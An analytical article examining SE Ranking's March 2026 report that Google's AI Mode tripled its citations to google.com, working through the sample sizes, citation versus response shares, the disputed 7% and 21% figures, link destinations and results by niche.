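# How often Google's AI Mode cites Google: the SE Ranking report of March 2026

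## What is Google's AI Mode, and what counts as a citation in it?

In February 2026, 17.42% of the citations in Google's AI Mode led to google.com, up from 5.7% in June 2025. Deda (2026) reported the rise in *Is Google stealing your clicks in AI Mode?*, written for the software company SE Ranking, and found that google.com received more citations than the next six domains combined.

AI Mode is a form of Google Search that answers a query with written text and links instead of a ranked list of pages. A citation here means any of those links, whether it appears in the text or in a separate block or panel.

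SE Ranking sells software for search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of getting web pages to appear prominently in search results. Its AI Mode Tracker records where AI Mode mentions a customer's brand and which websites AI Mode links to. The company advertises the tracker in both of its studies of AI Mode. SE Ranking therefore stands to gain when site owners worry about AI Mode.

### How AI Mode answers a query

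Users can open AI Mode from Google's search page or the Google app, then type a question, speak it, or upload an image or a PDF. They can ask follow-up questions, and AI Mode uses the earlier ones as context. Google's help page describes the feature as a way to ask questions that might once have taken several searches.

The process starts with what Google calls query fan-out. A language model splits the question into subtopics and writes a search query for each. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might then search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent weeds.

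These searches run at the same time and cover more than the web. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a paper from the test phase, also lists several of Google's own sources: the Knowledge Graph, which is a database of facts about people, places and things; data about the physical world; and shopping data for billions of products. Part of an answer may therefore rest on material that Google holds, for which an outside website is not the obvious thing to link to.

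The ranking systems of ordinary Search pick out relevant and recent pages, and a model from Google's Gemini family then writes the answer from the information in them, so it does not rely only on its training. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Google has changed the model several times. The test version of March 2025 ran on a custom version of Gemini 2.0, and by spring 2026 users could select Gemini 3 Pro from a menu. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI Mode has also offered Gemini 4 Argon since October 2026, though among consumers only to paying subscribers.

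Finally, Google describes the links as pointing to pages that support the information in the answer, and adds that its models keep finding supporting pages while they generate the text. The 2025 paper also says that Google was training the models to judge when a link is useful, such as a hyperlink in the text where the user probably wants to finish a task on another site, like booking tickets. An outside page can appear only if Google already has it in its index and can show it in ordinary results with a snippet (a short extract). The site must also be included in the AI features through Search Console, Google's service for site owners.

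Google published its fuller documentation on this last step after SE Ranking had collected both of its samples. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported the documentation as new on 24 November 2026. The documentation may therefore describe a system that differs in places from the one SE Ranking measured.

AI Mode shows a set of web links instead of a written answer when Google's systems have too little confidence in the quality of the response. In the test phase, Google expected this to happen mostly with questions about current events, where up-to-the-minute accuracy matters.

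### How it differs from an AI Overview

An AI Overview is the shorter AI-written summary that Google places above its ordinary search results. It appears without the user asking for it, when Google's systems determine that it adds something to the results below. Google's *AI features and your website* says that it often does not appear. AI Mode, by contrast, gives a written answer to nearly every query. *AI Mode research* (Khromova, 2025) reports that when SE Ranking ran 10,000 search phrases through both features in June 2025, AI Mode answered 9,734 and only 4,368 produced an AI Overview.

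AI Mode is also built differently from AI Overviews. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* (2026) summarises an explanation by Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search. According to this account, an AI Overview is a normal search with a few fan-out queries, and the summary runs on top of the older retrieval and ranking systems. AI Mode also draws on Search but has newer infrastructure and a larger platform of its own.

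AI Mode and AI Overviews mostly link to different pages. Khromova compared the 4,281 queries for which SE Ranking had data from both. On average, the two answers to a query had 10.7% of their links and 16% of their domains in common. So a citation figure for AI Overviews is poor evidence about AI Mode, even when data on both come from the same company and the same list of queries.

The boundary has since become less clear to users. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), told investors in July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, that Google had recently combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience. Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that in October he described a merger of both with traditional Search.

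### Launch, spread and users

Google first offered AI Mode in March 2025 as an opt-in experiment, beginning with subscribers to one of its paid plans. It launched AI Mode to the general public in the United States that May at I/O, its annual developer conference. SE Ranking took its first sample about a month later, on 20 June.

By late August 2025, AI Mode was available in English in 180 countries. In October, Google added more than 35 languages and more than 40 countries and territories, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Adams and Sinclair, two Google managers who wrote about the rollout for advertisers, put the new total at over 200 countries and territories. They also reported over 100 million monthly users in the United States and India alone.

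In May 2026, Google vice president Mohan (2026) reported in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* that AI Mode had more than one billion monthly active users worldwide, and Pichai repeated the figure in July. Mohan added that the number of AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch and that the average query was three times as long as a traditional search query. The monthly count includes people who used AI Mode only once as well as daily users, and it does not show what share of all Google searches go through AI Mode. The Gemini app, a separate chatbot, has its own count of one billion monthly users, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in October 2026.

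### The links a user sees

AI Mode answers contain many links. In June 2025 SE Ranking counted 122,617 of them in its 9,734 answers, or 12.6 per answer on average, and sorted them by their position on the screen:

| Position of the link | Links | Share of all links |
|---|---|---|
| Separate block to the right of the text | 111,392 | 90.8% |
| Inside the text | 10,915 | 8.9% |
| List that imitates ordinary search results | 310 | 0.3% |

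The right-hand block lists links beside the answer, like a bibliography. The links inside the text are normal hyperlinks. Of these 10,915 links, 6,833 (62.6%) led to google.com, mostly to listings of local businesses. Google's share of all links was 5.7%, so a reader who looked only at the text would have seen links to Google far more often than that figure suggests.

The imitation results appeared in only 79 answers. Some were lists of up to ten links that looked like a standard results page, and others were pairs of links titled "Quick results from the web". The vast majority of the links went to pages that also ranked in the top ten of Google's ordinary results for the same query. Khromova connects the imitation results with Google's practice of showing web results when confidence in an answer is low.

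These proportions describe the screen of June 2025, and Google has redesigned it since. Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, announced in May that answers would contain more links, placed next to the relevant text, and that many would end by suggesting articles for further reading. Southern (2026), in *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses*, reported that in October Google began to move the links in the text higher up and to expand the carousels (rows of links that scroll sideways) that highlight a user's Preferred Sources. The share of links inside the text is probably above 8.9% now.

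### What opens on a click

A link's position on the screen is little guide to where it goes. An ordinary link to an outside site takes the user there in one click. Since the May 2026 update, desktop users who hover over such a link in the text see a small preview with the site's name or the page's title. Google introduced the preview because people hesitate to click when they are unsure where a link leads.

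A link to a Google Business Profile, Google's own listing for a business, keeps the user on Google. In SE Ranking's June 2025 tests, clicking one opened a window on the right of the screen with the business's name, address, telephone number, reviews and photos. A "More about" button at the bottom led to ordinary Google results for that business.

Search-page links go to google.com and open a page or panel of ordinary Google search results. Deda describes the results as appearing in the panel to the right of the answer. The user must then click a result to reach an outside page. These links are easy to confuse with the imitation results of June 2025, which looked like a results page but linked straight to websites. Khromova found no direct search-page links in the June 2025 answers.

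Each of these links counts as one citation, even if it doesn't name the source of a statement, as a citation normally would. A link that opens a new page of search results doesn't support any particular sentence in the answer, but it adds to Google's total just as a link to a newspaper article adds to the newspaper's.

### Citation share and response share

Two common measures of how often a website appears in AI answers can give very different numbers for the same material. Citation share is the number of citations to one domain divided by all citations in the sample. Response share is the proportion of answers that contain at least one link of a given kind.

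Suppose AI Mode gives ten answers with ten links each, and every answer includes exactly one link to google.com. Google's citation share is 10%, because ten of the hundred links go to Google, and its response share is 100%, because all ten answers contain a Google link. If the same ten Google links were all in a single answer, the citation share would still be 10%, but the response share would fall to 10%.

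SE Ranking's figures of 5.7% and 17.42% are citation shares. The first is 6,971 links to google.com divided by 122,617 total links. Khromova's data also show how much links can cluster in practice. Links to Business Profiles made up 5.6% of all links (6,824) and appeared in 9.2% of answers (902). Answers with any such links therefore averaged between seven and eight of them, as one would expect when a user asks for a local service and receives a list of firms.

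Press coverage has mixed up the two measures. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, wrote that Google cited itself in 5.7% of AI Mode answers in June 2025. That cannot be right, because the Business Profile links alone appeared in 9.2% of answers. SE Ranking's own report of March 2026 contains the same mistake, in a comment by an outside expert, Yagmur Simsek, who says Google cites itself in nearly 18% of "responses".

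The report also mentions an earlier SE Ranking finding that Google linked to itself in over 43% of AI Overview responses in the United States. Comparing this figure with the 17.42% for AI Mode doesn't show that AI Overviews favour Google more heavily, because the 43% is a share of responses. An AI Overview with one Google link among a dozen others counts in full. The "impression share" that Google reports to site owners in Search Console is also a response share. It measures how often AI answers to a group of related queries included a link to the owner's site.

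## What did SE Ranking measure, and where do the figures of 7% and 21% come from?

SE Ranking's figures of 5.7% and 17.42% come from two samples. For each one, the company ran a list of keywords (phrases people type into a search engine) through AI Mode and counted how many of the links led to each domain.

The other two figures, 7% and 21%, come from a trade newsletter and seem to count YouTube, which Google owns, together with google.com. SE Ranking's data support this for the 7%, but the text of its report doesn't include the number needed to check the 21%.

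### The two samples

| | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Date of collection | 20 June 2025 | 12 February 2026 |
| Keywords | 10,000 | 68,313, in 20 niches |
| Country | United States | Not stated |
| Answers from AI Mode | 9,734 | Not stated |
| Citations | 122,617 | 1,321,398 |
| Citations per keyword | 12.3 | 19.3 |
| Citations to google.com | 6,971 | About 230,000 |
| Share of google.com | 5.7% | 17.42% |
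| Runs of the same list | Three | Not stated |

The citations per keyword and the figure of 230,000 are calculated from SE Ranking's totals. A niche is one of the subject categories, such as travel or insurance, that the company uses to sort its keywords.

SE Ranking ran the June list three times on the same day, with some Google accounts logged in and others not. The published figures come from searches without a login, though Khromova reports similar results in all the runs. AI Mode's links change a great deal from one search to the next, and any two runs had only 18.5% to 19% of their page addresses in common, but Google.com's share stayed between 5.5% and 5.7%. A share measured over thousands of keywords is evidently much steadier than the links in any one answer, so someone who tries a handful of searches at home is unlikely to find either of SE Ranking's percentages.

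Deda describes the February sample more briefly. In the methodology note, Deda gives the date and the number of keywords, niches and citations, and says that all the data came from SE Ranking's own tools. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Cites Itself More Often, With More Organic Links*, a news story about the report, identifies these tools as the Keyword Research Tool and the AI Mode Tracker. Deda does not say whether the original 10,000 keywords were among the 68,313, which matters for any comparison over time.

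The second sample has nearly seven times as many keywords as the first and nearly eleven times as many citations, because it averaged more links per keyword. Answers with many links count for more in a citation share, and the June answers had between one and 58 links, so the share in a typical answer may differ noticeably from 17.42%.

### How far google.com is ahead of other sites

In February, google.com received more citations than YouTube, Facebook, Reddit, Amazon, the job site Indeed and the property site Zillow combined. Deda's text does not give the six domains' individual shares, but together they received less than google.com's 17.42%, an average of under 2.9% each. More than 65% of citations therefore went to domains other than these seven.

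Google.com was already in first place in June 2025, with a smaller lead:

| Domain, June 2025 | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| google.com | 6,971 | 5.7% |
| Indeed | 2,202 | 1.8% |
| English Wikipedia | 1,978 | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 1,799 | 1.5% |
| YouTube | 1,693 | 1.4% |
| NerdWallet (personal finance) | 1,523 | 1.2% |

At that point google.com had more citations than the next three domains combined (5,979) but fewer than the next four (7,672). Neither Wikipedia nor NerdWallet is among the six names in the February claim. Their absence may be due to the new keywords as much as to any change in AI Mode.

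Deda also writes that nearly one in five citations comes from Google, but 17.42% is closer to one in six. "One in five" fits better when YouTube is included, which Deda says brings the total to "around 20%".

### Where 7% and 21% come from

Both numbers appear in Search Engine Journal's *AI Mode Data, Ask Maps & Branded Queries Go Live*, an issue of its weekly newsletter dated 13 March 2026, one week after SE Ranking published its report. Under "Key Facts", the newsletter states that self-citations rose from 7% to 21% of all AI Mode citations. The only source it gives for either number is SE Ranking's report, but neither appears in the report's text.

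The item does not mention YouTube, but its references to Google's "own properties" and to citations that go to "a Google property" suggest a broader count than google.com alone. It also quotes a LinkedIn post by Mordy Oberstein, SE Ranking's head of brand, who puts citations "to Google itself" at 17%. The item does not explain why this differs from its other figure for what looks like the same thing.

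The newsletter refers readers to Search Engine Journal's full news story, which gives different figures again. It reports a rise from 5% to 17%, or roughly 20% with YouTube included. Search Engine Journal gave the same 17% and about 20% when it discussed the March finding again in July 2026.

Adding the citations for Google.com and YouTube in the June 2025 data gives the 7% figure. Google.com had 6,971 citations and YouTube had 1,693, which makes 8,664 out of 122,617, or 7.1%. YouTube's share varied between 1.2% and 1.4% across the three runs, but even the lowest shares for both domains add up to 6.7%, so the total rounds to 7% in every run. Search Engine Journal did not show its calculation, but this consistency is good evidence that it counted these two domains.

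The 21% figure for February 2026 can't be checked with the same sum, because the text of Deda's report does not give YouTube's share of citations in that sample. That share would have to be about 3.6% to raise the total from 17.42% to 21%. If 21% is rounded, any share from about 3.1% to 4.1% would fit.

Deda's "around 20%" suggests a somewhat lower figure. Taken literally, it leaves about 2.6% for YouTube, but a writer could reasonably use "around 20%" for a total of 20.6% or even 21%. The ranking of domains doesn't settle the question, because YouTube could be in second place with either 2.6% or 3.6%. YouTube's share would have nearly doubled since June if it is now 2.6%, and grown to more than two and a half times its June level if it is 3.6%.

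Search Engine Journal may also have reached 21% by counting further Google sites outside google.com. Or someone may have multiplied the 7% by three, since SE Ranking's main finding was that the share had tripled. The newsletter contains no evidence that favours one explanation over another.

The 21% is therefore unconfirmed, though it is compatible with what SE Ranking wrote and may well be correct. Anyone who wants to use it should first look for YouTube's share in the chart alongside the report's ranking of the most cited domains. A share near 3.6% would confirm the newsletter's figure, and one near 2.6% would mean the right total is 20%.

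### What happens when the pairs get mixed

The uncertainty over YouTube has little effect on the claim that Google's share tripled. The share for Google.com alone grew by a factor of 3.1. With YouTube included, the factor is 2.8 if the February total was 20% and 3.0 if it was 21%.

Taking the first number from one pair and the second from the other distorts the increase. A rise "from 5.7% to 21%" looks like a factor of 3.7 because it includes YouTube only at the end. A rise "from 7% to 17%" includes YouTube only at the start, which lowers the factor to about 2.5.

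SE Ranking found that 59% of the February links to google.com opened ordinary search results. Links to google.com, not counting YouTube, made up 17.42% of all citations, so links to search results made up about 10.3% (59% of 17.42%). Applying the 59% to the newsletter's 21% would give 12.4%, which is too high.

### Other errors in the coverage

SE Ranking collected its two samples 237 days apart, so self-citations tripled in just under eight months, not the nine months reported in both the newsletter and the news story. Nine months is roughly the time from the first data collection in June to the articles' publication in March, which includes several weeks after SE Ranking had finished measuring. Deda's own phrase, "in less than a year", is less precise but correct.

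The news story's starting figure of 5% is also too low. Search Engine Journal seems to have dropped the decimals from 5.7%, which rounds to 6%. The difference is small, but the shortened figures overstate the growth, since going from 5% to 17% is a 3.4-fold increase.

The same story describes AI Mode's 17% as "lower than the June rate", although that rate was 5.7%. The description makes sense only if "the June rate" means the 43% for AI Overviews, which is a share of responses and is for a different product.

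Search Engine Land's *Google’s AI Mode is citing Google more than any other site* wrongly presents the 5.7% as a share of answers. SE Ranking did not publish the share of answers with any google.com link, but its counts put it between about 9% and 11%. The minimum is the 902 answers with Business Profile links (9.2% by SE Ranking's figure). Only 147 of the 6,971 google.com links went to anything other than a Business Profile. If each of those 147 was in a different answer, and none of these answers had a Business Profile link, the total would reach its maximum of 1,049 answers, or 10.8%.

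No such estimate is possible for February 2026. Deda gives neither the number of answers nor the number that contained a Google link.

### Which figure to quote

| Claim | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI Mode citations that lead to google.com | 5.7% | 17.42% |
| Share that lead to google.com or YouTube | 7.1% | Around 20% |
| Share of answers with at least one google.com link | 9.2% to 10.8% | Not published |

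A description of the rise in self-citation should say that google.com's share of citations rose from 5.7% to 17.42%. For google.com and YouTube together, the figures are 7.1% and around 20%. Any use of the 21% figure should name Search Engine Journal's newsletter as the source, unless YouTube's February share turns out to support it.

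## Which Google pages are cited, and on which subjects?

In June 2025, nearly every link from AI Mode to google.com opened a Business Profile. By February 2026, most opened a page of ordinary search results, which no link in the June sample did.

Of the 6,971 google.com links in June, 6,824 (97.9%) went to Business Profiles. Another 137 went to Google Travel, the company's pages for flights and hotels. That leaves ten links for everything else, including Google Finance, which Khromova says is rarely cited. AI Mode did not link to other AI Mode answers.

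Deda reports that 59% of google.com links in February opened search results and 36.1% opened Business Profiles. The rest went to Google Support, the company's help pages (1.7%), Google Flights (0.1%) and other Google properties (3.1%). Of roughly 230,000 google.com links, that is about 136,000 to search results, 83,000 to Business Profiles and 230 to Google Flights.

AI Mode linked to Business Profiles more often in February than in June, about 1.2 times per keyword compared with 0.7. Their share of Google's links still fell from 97.9% to 36.1%, because in February AI Mode also produced about two search-page links per keyword.

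### Where the rise came from

The percentages so far are shares of the citations to Google's own pages. Multiplying them by Google's share of all AI Mode citations gives each kind of page's share of the total. In February, search-page links made up 10.28% of all citations (59% of 17.42%), and Business Profiles made up 6.29% (36.1% of 17.42%). The June figures are calculated directly from the counts, with 6,824 of 122,617 citations equal to 5.57%.

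| Destination | Share of all citations, June 2025 | Share of all citations, February 2026 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search pages | 0% | 10.28% | +10.28 |
| Business Profiles | 5.57% | 6.29% | +0.72 |
| Other google.com pages | 0.12% | 0.85% | +0.73 |
| All google.com pages | 5.69% | 17.42% | +11.73 |

Search-page links therefore account for 88% of the rise in Google's share (10.28 of 11.73 points). Business Profiles and the other Google pages account for about 6% each.

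If SE Ranking had left search-page links out of the count, Google's share in February would have been 7.96%. Those links made up 10.28 of every 100 citations, and 7.14 of the remaining 89.72 went to google.com. The June figure would still be 5.7%, because that sample had no search-page links. Google's share would therefore have grown by about two-fifths instead of tripling.

Both calculations assume the two samples are comparable, but a different mix of niches in February could have changed the shares by itself. It could explain the small rise in Business Profiles, because the new keywords could easily include more questions about restaurants. It is much less likely to explain why search-page links, which were absent from 9,734 answers in June, appeared about twice per keyword eight months later.

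### What the reader gets from each kind of link

A Business Profile contains facts about a particular place. If AI Mode writes that a restaurant is open on Mondays, the reader can check this against the opening hours listed in the profile. The profile may be out of date, but it is at least relevant to the statement.

A link to a search page offers nothing comparable. The results may match the answer, contradict it or cover something else, and they can change from day to day. A reader checking a sentence has to look through them for the relevant passage, much as if AI Mode had given no source and the reader had run a new search.

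By Google's description, such links are suggestions for further searching rather than evidence. Google added them to AI Overviews in the spring of 2025, some months before they showed up in SE Ranking's data for AI Mode. A spokesperson said at the time that the links would help people "more easily explore topics and discover relevant websites", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Official* (2025). The spokesperson compared them to "People also search for", Google's list of related searches.

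Links that run another Google search can still make up most of the links in an answer. Deda's report includes an X post by Wil Reynolds, who found that 15 of the 17 links in one AI Overview did this.

Some search pages opened from AI Mode have contained more than a list of websites. Five days after SE Ranking took its February sample, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Links In Recipe AI Overviews* (2026) reported that Tom Critchlow had seen AI Mode answers in which dish names were links. Clicking one opened a cross between a search page and a knowledge panel (Google's box of facts about a person or thing), with an AI Overview at the top. Adam Gallagher of the recipe site Inspired Taste could not reproduce this, so it may have been a limited test.

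The 59% may also include some links to product cards, which show a product's price and sellers. Profound, a company that tracks citations in AI answers, lists Google's Product Knowledge Panels under web addresses that begin with google.com/search, like those of ordinary search pages. Deda does not explain how SE Ranking distinguished the kinds of link. If it used only the address, it would have counted links to these cards as links to search results. The cards supply facts, so the share of Google links that support nothing could be somewhat below 59%.

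A link to a Business Profile does not necessarily show where AI Mode found its information. *AI Search Optimization for Hotels* (Takahashi, 2026), an article for the hotel-technology vendor Prostay, summarises a Hotelrank study of 4,000 queries across eight cities. Of the links attached to hotels in AI Mode's answers, 79% went to a Business Profile, 16.3% to the hotel's own website and 3.6% to online travel agencies such as Booking.com. Yet those agencies supplied 46.6% of the citations that the study classed as sources. So the page that opens when a user clicks on a hotel's name is often not the page that informed the recommendation. Takahashi's account is second-hand, and he sometimes writes "clicks" where the study counted links, but that wording cannot explain the gap between 3.6% and 46.6%.

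Links to Google's search pages could affect more kinds of sites than links to Business Profiles did. Search Engine Journal points out that when AI Mode's links to Google went almost entirely to Business Profiles, they mattered mainly for local search. AI Mode can add a search-page link to an answer on any subject, so recipe sites and software reviews could also lose visitors to Google.

### Does this prove that SEO still matters?

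Deda mentions in passing that the search results in the panel prove "that traditional SEO still matters". The idea is that a site that ranks well in ordinary Search will also appear in the panel, where AI Mode users can find it. Search Engine Journal drew the same conclusion about day-to-day SEO work.

The conclusion is probably right, but the 59% is weak evidence for it. It shows that AI Mode often links to ordinary search results, but doesn't measure how many people use those links. A site gains a visitor only if the user opens the panel and then chooses that site from the list.

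The searches that the panels run also matter, but Deda does not report them. Suppose AI Mode recommends five hotels in Lisbon and links each name to a search for that hotel. A travel magazine that ranks first for "best hotels in Lisbon" might gain nothing from those links, because its article may rank far lower in searches for each hotel. Deda's advice to site owners is less optimistic than the remark about SEO. Deda says direct-link citations are losing value because AI Mode now often sends users to Google's results first, and recommends working on how often AI answers mention a brand.

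A better test is to compare the pages AI Mode links to directly with those that rank well in ordinary Search. Khromova did this for 9,721 of the June queries and found an average overlap of 14% between the pages AI Mode linked to and Google's top ten. Khromova concluded that AI Mode follows different rules from standard SEO.

The 14% figure understates the connection. Answers had 12.6 links on average, and an average of 2.5 pages per query appeared in both the answer and the top ten search results, so about one link in five went to a top-ten page. The 14% seems to be a share of both lists combined. When Khromova extended the comparison to the top 20, the number of shared pages rose to 3.2 but the percentage fell to 12%, which makes sense only if the longer list of search results also enlarged the total.

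Two other sellers of SEO software have measured how much AI Mode's citations overlap with Google's top search results. seoClarity found that 20% of AI Mode citations came from the top 20 results. AI Mode cited the first-ranked page for 27% of queries, the second for 21% and the third for 17%. *How Google's AI Mode Compares to Traditional Search and Other LLMs* (Yudina and Harsel, 2025), a study for Semrush, found a 32% overlap between the links beside the answer and Google's top ten. The companies used different queries and probably different formulas, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

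In all three studies, most of the pages that AI Mode linked to did not rank near the top for the user's query. But seoClarity's figures show that a page is more likely to be linked to as its rank rises from third to first. Query fan-out, in which AI Mode writes its own searches, may reconcile these findings, since a page that does not rank for the user's query may rank very well for one of those searches.

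SE Ranking's *How to optimize for AI Mode* adds that a website's traffic from ordinary Google results was the factor most closely correlated with citations in AI Mode, ahead of the number of other sites that link to it. Large, well-known websites attract both search visitors and citations, so a small site that raised its search traffic might not get more citations as a result.

Google's own eligibility rule is the strongest support. A site can't get a direct link unless its pages can appear in ordinary search results with a snippet, no matter how many search-page links AI Mode displays.

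### Results by niche

Google.com was the most cited domain in 19 of SE Ranking's 20 niches, but the size of its share varied enormously. Deda gives details for six of them:

| Niche | Share of citations that lead to google.com |
|---|---|
| Travel | 53.18% |
| Entertainment and Hobbies | 48.74% |
| Real Estate | 30.54% |
| Insurance | 6.48% |
| Finance | 5.13% |
| Career and Jobs | Not stated; Indeed has 3.1 times as many citations |

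Google.com's share of citations varied widely among the niches where it ranked first. In Travel, it received more citations than all other websites combined. In Finance, it ranked first with only 5.13%, because AI Mode spread the remaining citations over so many sites that none of them reached that share. The overall figure of 17.42% is far from all five published shares, and it depends on how many keywords SE Ranking took from each niche.

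Career and Jobs is the only niche where google.com came second, behind Indeed. Given the ratio between their shares, Google's can be at most 24.4%, since the two can't add up to more than 100%. It is probably well below that, because LinkedIn also received many citations.

SE Ranking doesn't explain the spread across subjects, so any explanation is inference. The most obvious one is that some subjects involve many places. A question about a weekend in Rome calls for hotels, restaurants and museums, and Google has a profile for nearly all of them. Google's *New ways to interact with information in AI Mode* credits the feature's answers partly to the company's up-to-date information about local businesses. Real Estate fits too, because estate agents are local businesses with profiles and reviews. Travel and real estate are also among the five sectors in which Profound found the most links to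 Business Profiles.

The format of travel answers would strengthen the effect. Travolution's *Propellic study shows direct bookings dominate 56% of flows* describes travel-planning sessions in AI Mode where links in the text and groups of local listings opened Business Profile cards. An answer that recommends eight restaurants can contain eight such links, while an answer explaining how a pension works has no comparable list of businesses. Google will therefore have a high share of citations in a niche with many lists of places, even if an unremarkable number of answers link to Google.

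Places are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If all 20 niches had the same number of citations, the Google links in Travel, Entertainment and Real Estate would make up 6.6% of all citations in the sample, more than the 6.3% that link to Business Profiles across all niches. The niches surely differ in size, but the comparison suggests that links to search pages make up a good part of Google's share even in these three.

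That would also help with Entertainment and Hobbies, which is hard to explain by places alone. Cinemas and concert halls have Business Profiles, but films, games, actors and knitting patterns do not. Answers on these subjects tend to contain many names, and AI Mode could link each one to a search, as it did with the dishes that Critchlow saw. Splitting each niche's Google links into search pages and Business Profiles would test this, but Deda gives the destinations only for the whole sample.

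The low shares at the other end of the table may reflect strong competition from specialist websites. People who ask about jobs want vacancies, which Indeed lists. Questions about loans or insurance often need a long explanation, which a site like NerdWallet provides but a Business Profile doesn't. Real Estate fits this explanation less well, because google.com received more citations there than Zillow, a specialist that is among the seven most cited domains in the entire sample.

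Google's share also doesn't seem to depend on whether the company runs a dedicated service for the subject. Finance has the lowest of the published shares, even though Google Finance exists. Travel has the highest, but Google Flights contributed almost nothing to it. Even if all of the roughly 230 links to Google Flights came from travel queries, they would be one in a thousand of Google's links.

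## How solid is the tripling, and did links to other sites become fewer?

Google's share of the links in AI Mode almost certainly grew between June 2025 and February 2026. The tripling is less certain, because SE Ranking may have used two quite different lists of keywords. By SE Ranking's totals, the average answer had about a third more links to other websites in February than in June, although their share of all links fell from 94.3% to 82.6%.

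### Links per answer

AI Mode's answers averaged 12.6 links in June 2025. Deda does not give the number of answers for February 2026, so the closest available figure is 19.3 links per keyword. Multiplying each average by Google's share gives the average number of links to google.com, and the rest went to other sites.

| Links | June 2025, per answer | February 2026, per keyword | February compared with June |
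|---|---|---|---|
| To google.com | 0.7 | 3.4 | 4.7 times as many |
| To other sites | 11.9 | 16.0 | 1.3 times as many |
| All links | 12.6 | 19.3 | 1.5 times as many |

Of every ten links that AI Mode added, about four led to google.com and six to other sites, including YouTube. Without YouTube, the increase in links to other sites would still be about 30%, whichever of the two estimates of YouTube's February share is right.

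Answers in AI Mode included more links to other sites even as Google's share grew, because the total number of links per answer rose. Search Engine Land warned site owners that they might see fewer direct links if Google increasingly cites itself. If the total had stayed at 12.6 links per answer, Google's share of 17.42% would have left other sites with 10.4 links instead of 11.9.

This comparison assumes that nearly every February keyword produced an answer. AI Mode answered 97.3% of the keywords in June, and SE Ranking's product page *Google AI Mode Tracker* states that AI Mode appears for all search queries. If the February rate was also 97.3%, the average answer had 16.4 links to other sites, and the increase was 38% instead of 34%. A lower rate would mean an even larger increase, so an error in this assumption can only understate the growth per answer.

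A bigger risk is that SE Ranking counted links differently in February than in June. The June count covered the links in the text, the block beside it and the few imitation search results. Deda does not say which positions the February count covered. If it included the websites shown inside the search panels that open from AI Mode, some of the 16 outside links were one click further away. The increase would disappear only if at least about a quarter of them (4.1 of 16.0) came from such a change in method.

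AI Mode may also link to the same page twice, once in the text and once beside it, in which case more links would not mean more websites. The repeat runs allow an estimate of how many websites each answer cited. Two runs of the same keyword had 3.7 domains in common on average, or about 27% of all the domains that appeared in either run, which implies eight or nine domains per answer. Khromova's figure for June, about 2.29 different websites per answer, doesn't measure this, because it is the 22,235 domains in the whole sample divided by the number of answers. *AI Citation drift*, a study by SISTRIX, another seller of SEO software, reports an average of 16.1 domains for American answers the following winter. The two companies used different questions, so the size of the gap means little, but these figures give no reason to think that the additional links were mostly repeats.

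### Why answers may have gained links

Google changed AI Mode in several ways between the two samples, and most of the changes were likely to add links. In August 2025, Search Engine Journal reported that Google had put carousels with several source links inside AI Mode answers on desktop. In November, Google's head of Search announced that Gemini 3 let query fan-out run even more searches and find pages it might previously have missed (Reid, 2025, *Google Search with Gemini 3*). At first, only paying subscribers in the United States could select that model. According to Search Engine Land, Google later made a faster version, Gemini 3 Flash, the default in AI Mode worldwide.

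In December, Stein and Zaidi (2025) wrote in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* that Google was adding more links to the text of AI Mode answers, along with short statements about why a link might be worth opening. None of these announcements includes a number, so they cannot confirm an increase of a third, but they make it likely that at least part of the increase came from changes to AI Mode itself.

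A different choice of keywords is a weaker explanation for the longer lists of links. Flow Agency (2025), a marketing firm, had SE Ranking run 5,085 keywords about human resources and workplace software through AI Mode. The answers averaged 12.28 sources, close to the 12.6 in SE Ranking's June sample, although the subjects were much narrower. The average varied with the purpose of the search, from 9.68 for people looking for a template to 12.95 for people about to buy something, but even the highest average was far below February's 19.3.

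### Are the two keyword lists comparable?

Google's share is much more sensitive to the choice of keywords than the number of links is. Two invented samples, each with 1,000 citations from Travel (where Google's share was 53.18%) and Finance (5.13%), show how far the total can move while those two shares stay exactly the same:

| Invented sample | Travel citations | Finance citations | Citations to google.com | Google's share |
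|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all finance | 10 | 990 | 56 | 5.6% |
| About a quarter travel | 260 | 740 | 176 | 17.6% |

Google's share triples in the last column only because the second sample has more questions about hotels and flights. The real lists are broader, and SE Ranking is unlikely to have gone from almost no travel questions to a quarter. A smaller shift would still matter, because every ten percentage points moved from Finance to Travel add 4.8 points to the total.

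Checking for such a shift would require the number of citations in each niche for both samples. SE Ranking did not publish these numbers for February, and Khromova does not break down the June list by subject. Deda also does not compare the same keywords at both dates.

For *AI Overviews Research* (Khromova, 2024), SE Ranking ran the same 100,013 keywords in January and June 2024, with about 5,000 in each of 20 niches. The number of keywords with an AI Overview fell from 18,455 to 8,718. A different mix of subjects could not explain the drop, because the keywords had not changed. SE Ranking could settle most of the doubt about AI Mode by rerunning the 10,000 keywords from June 2025.

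In a later SE Ranking study of AI Mode, *AI Mode now shows ads on nearly 1 in 3 commercial queries*, Khromova (2026) reports using about 2,500 keywords per niche. She found ads on 72.38% of pet keywords but only 2.64% of healthcare keywords, and warns that a different set of keywords could change which advertisers lead a niche.

The February sample may well have been split equally too, with about 3,400 keywords per niche. If every niche also had the same number of citations, google.com would need an average share of 13.6% in the 15 niches for which Deda gives no figure. That is plausible, since Deda names Travel, Entertainment and Real Estate as the niches where Google's lead is especially large. But it would only show that the February list was balanced, and the June list could still have had far fewer questions about places.

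### Why the rise is probably real

Khromova's volatility test rules out random variation between runs as the cause. For the 9,451 keywords that received an answer in all three June runs, an average of only 9.2% of the pages appeared every time, and for 2,006 keywords no page did.

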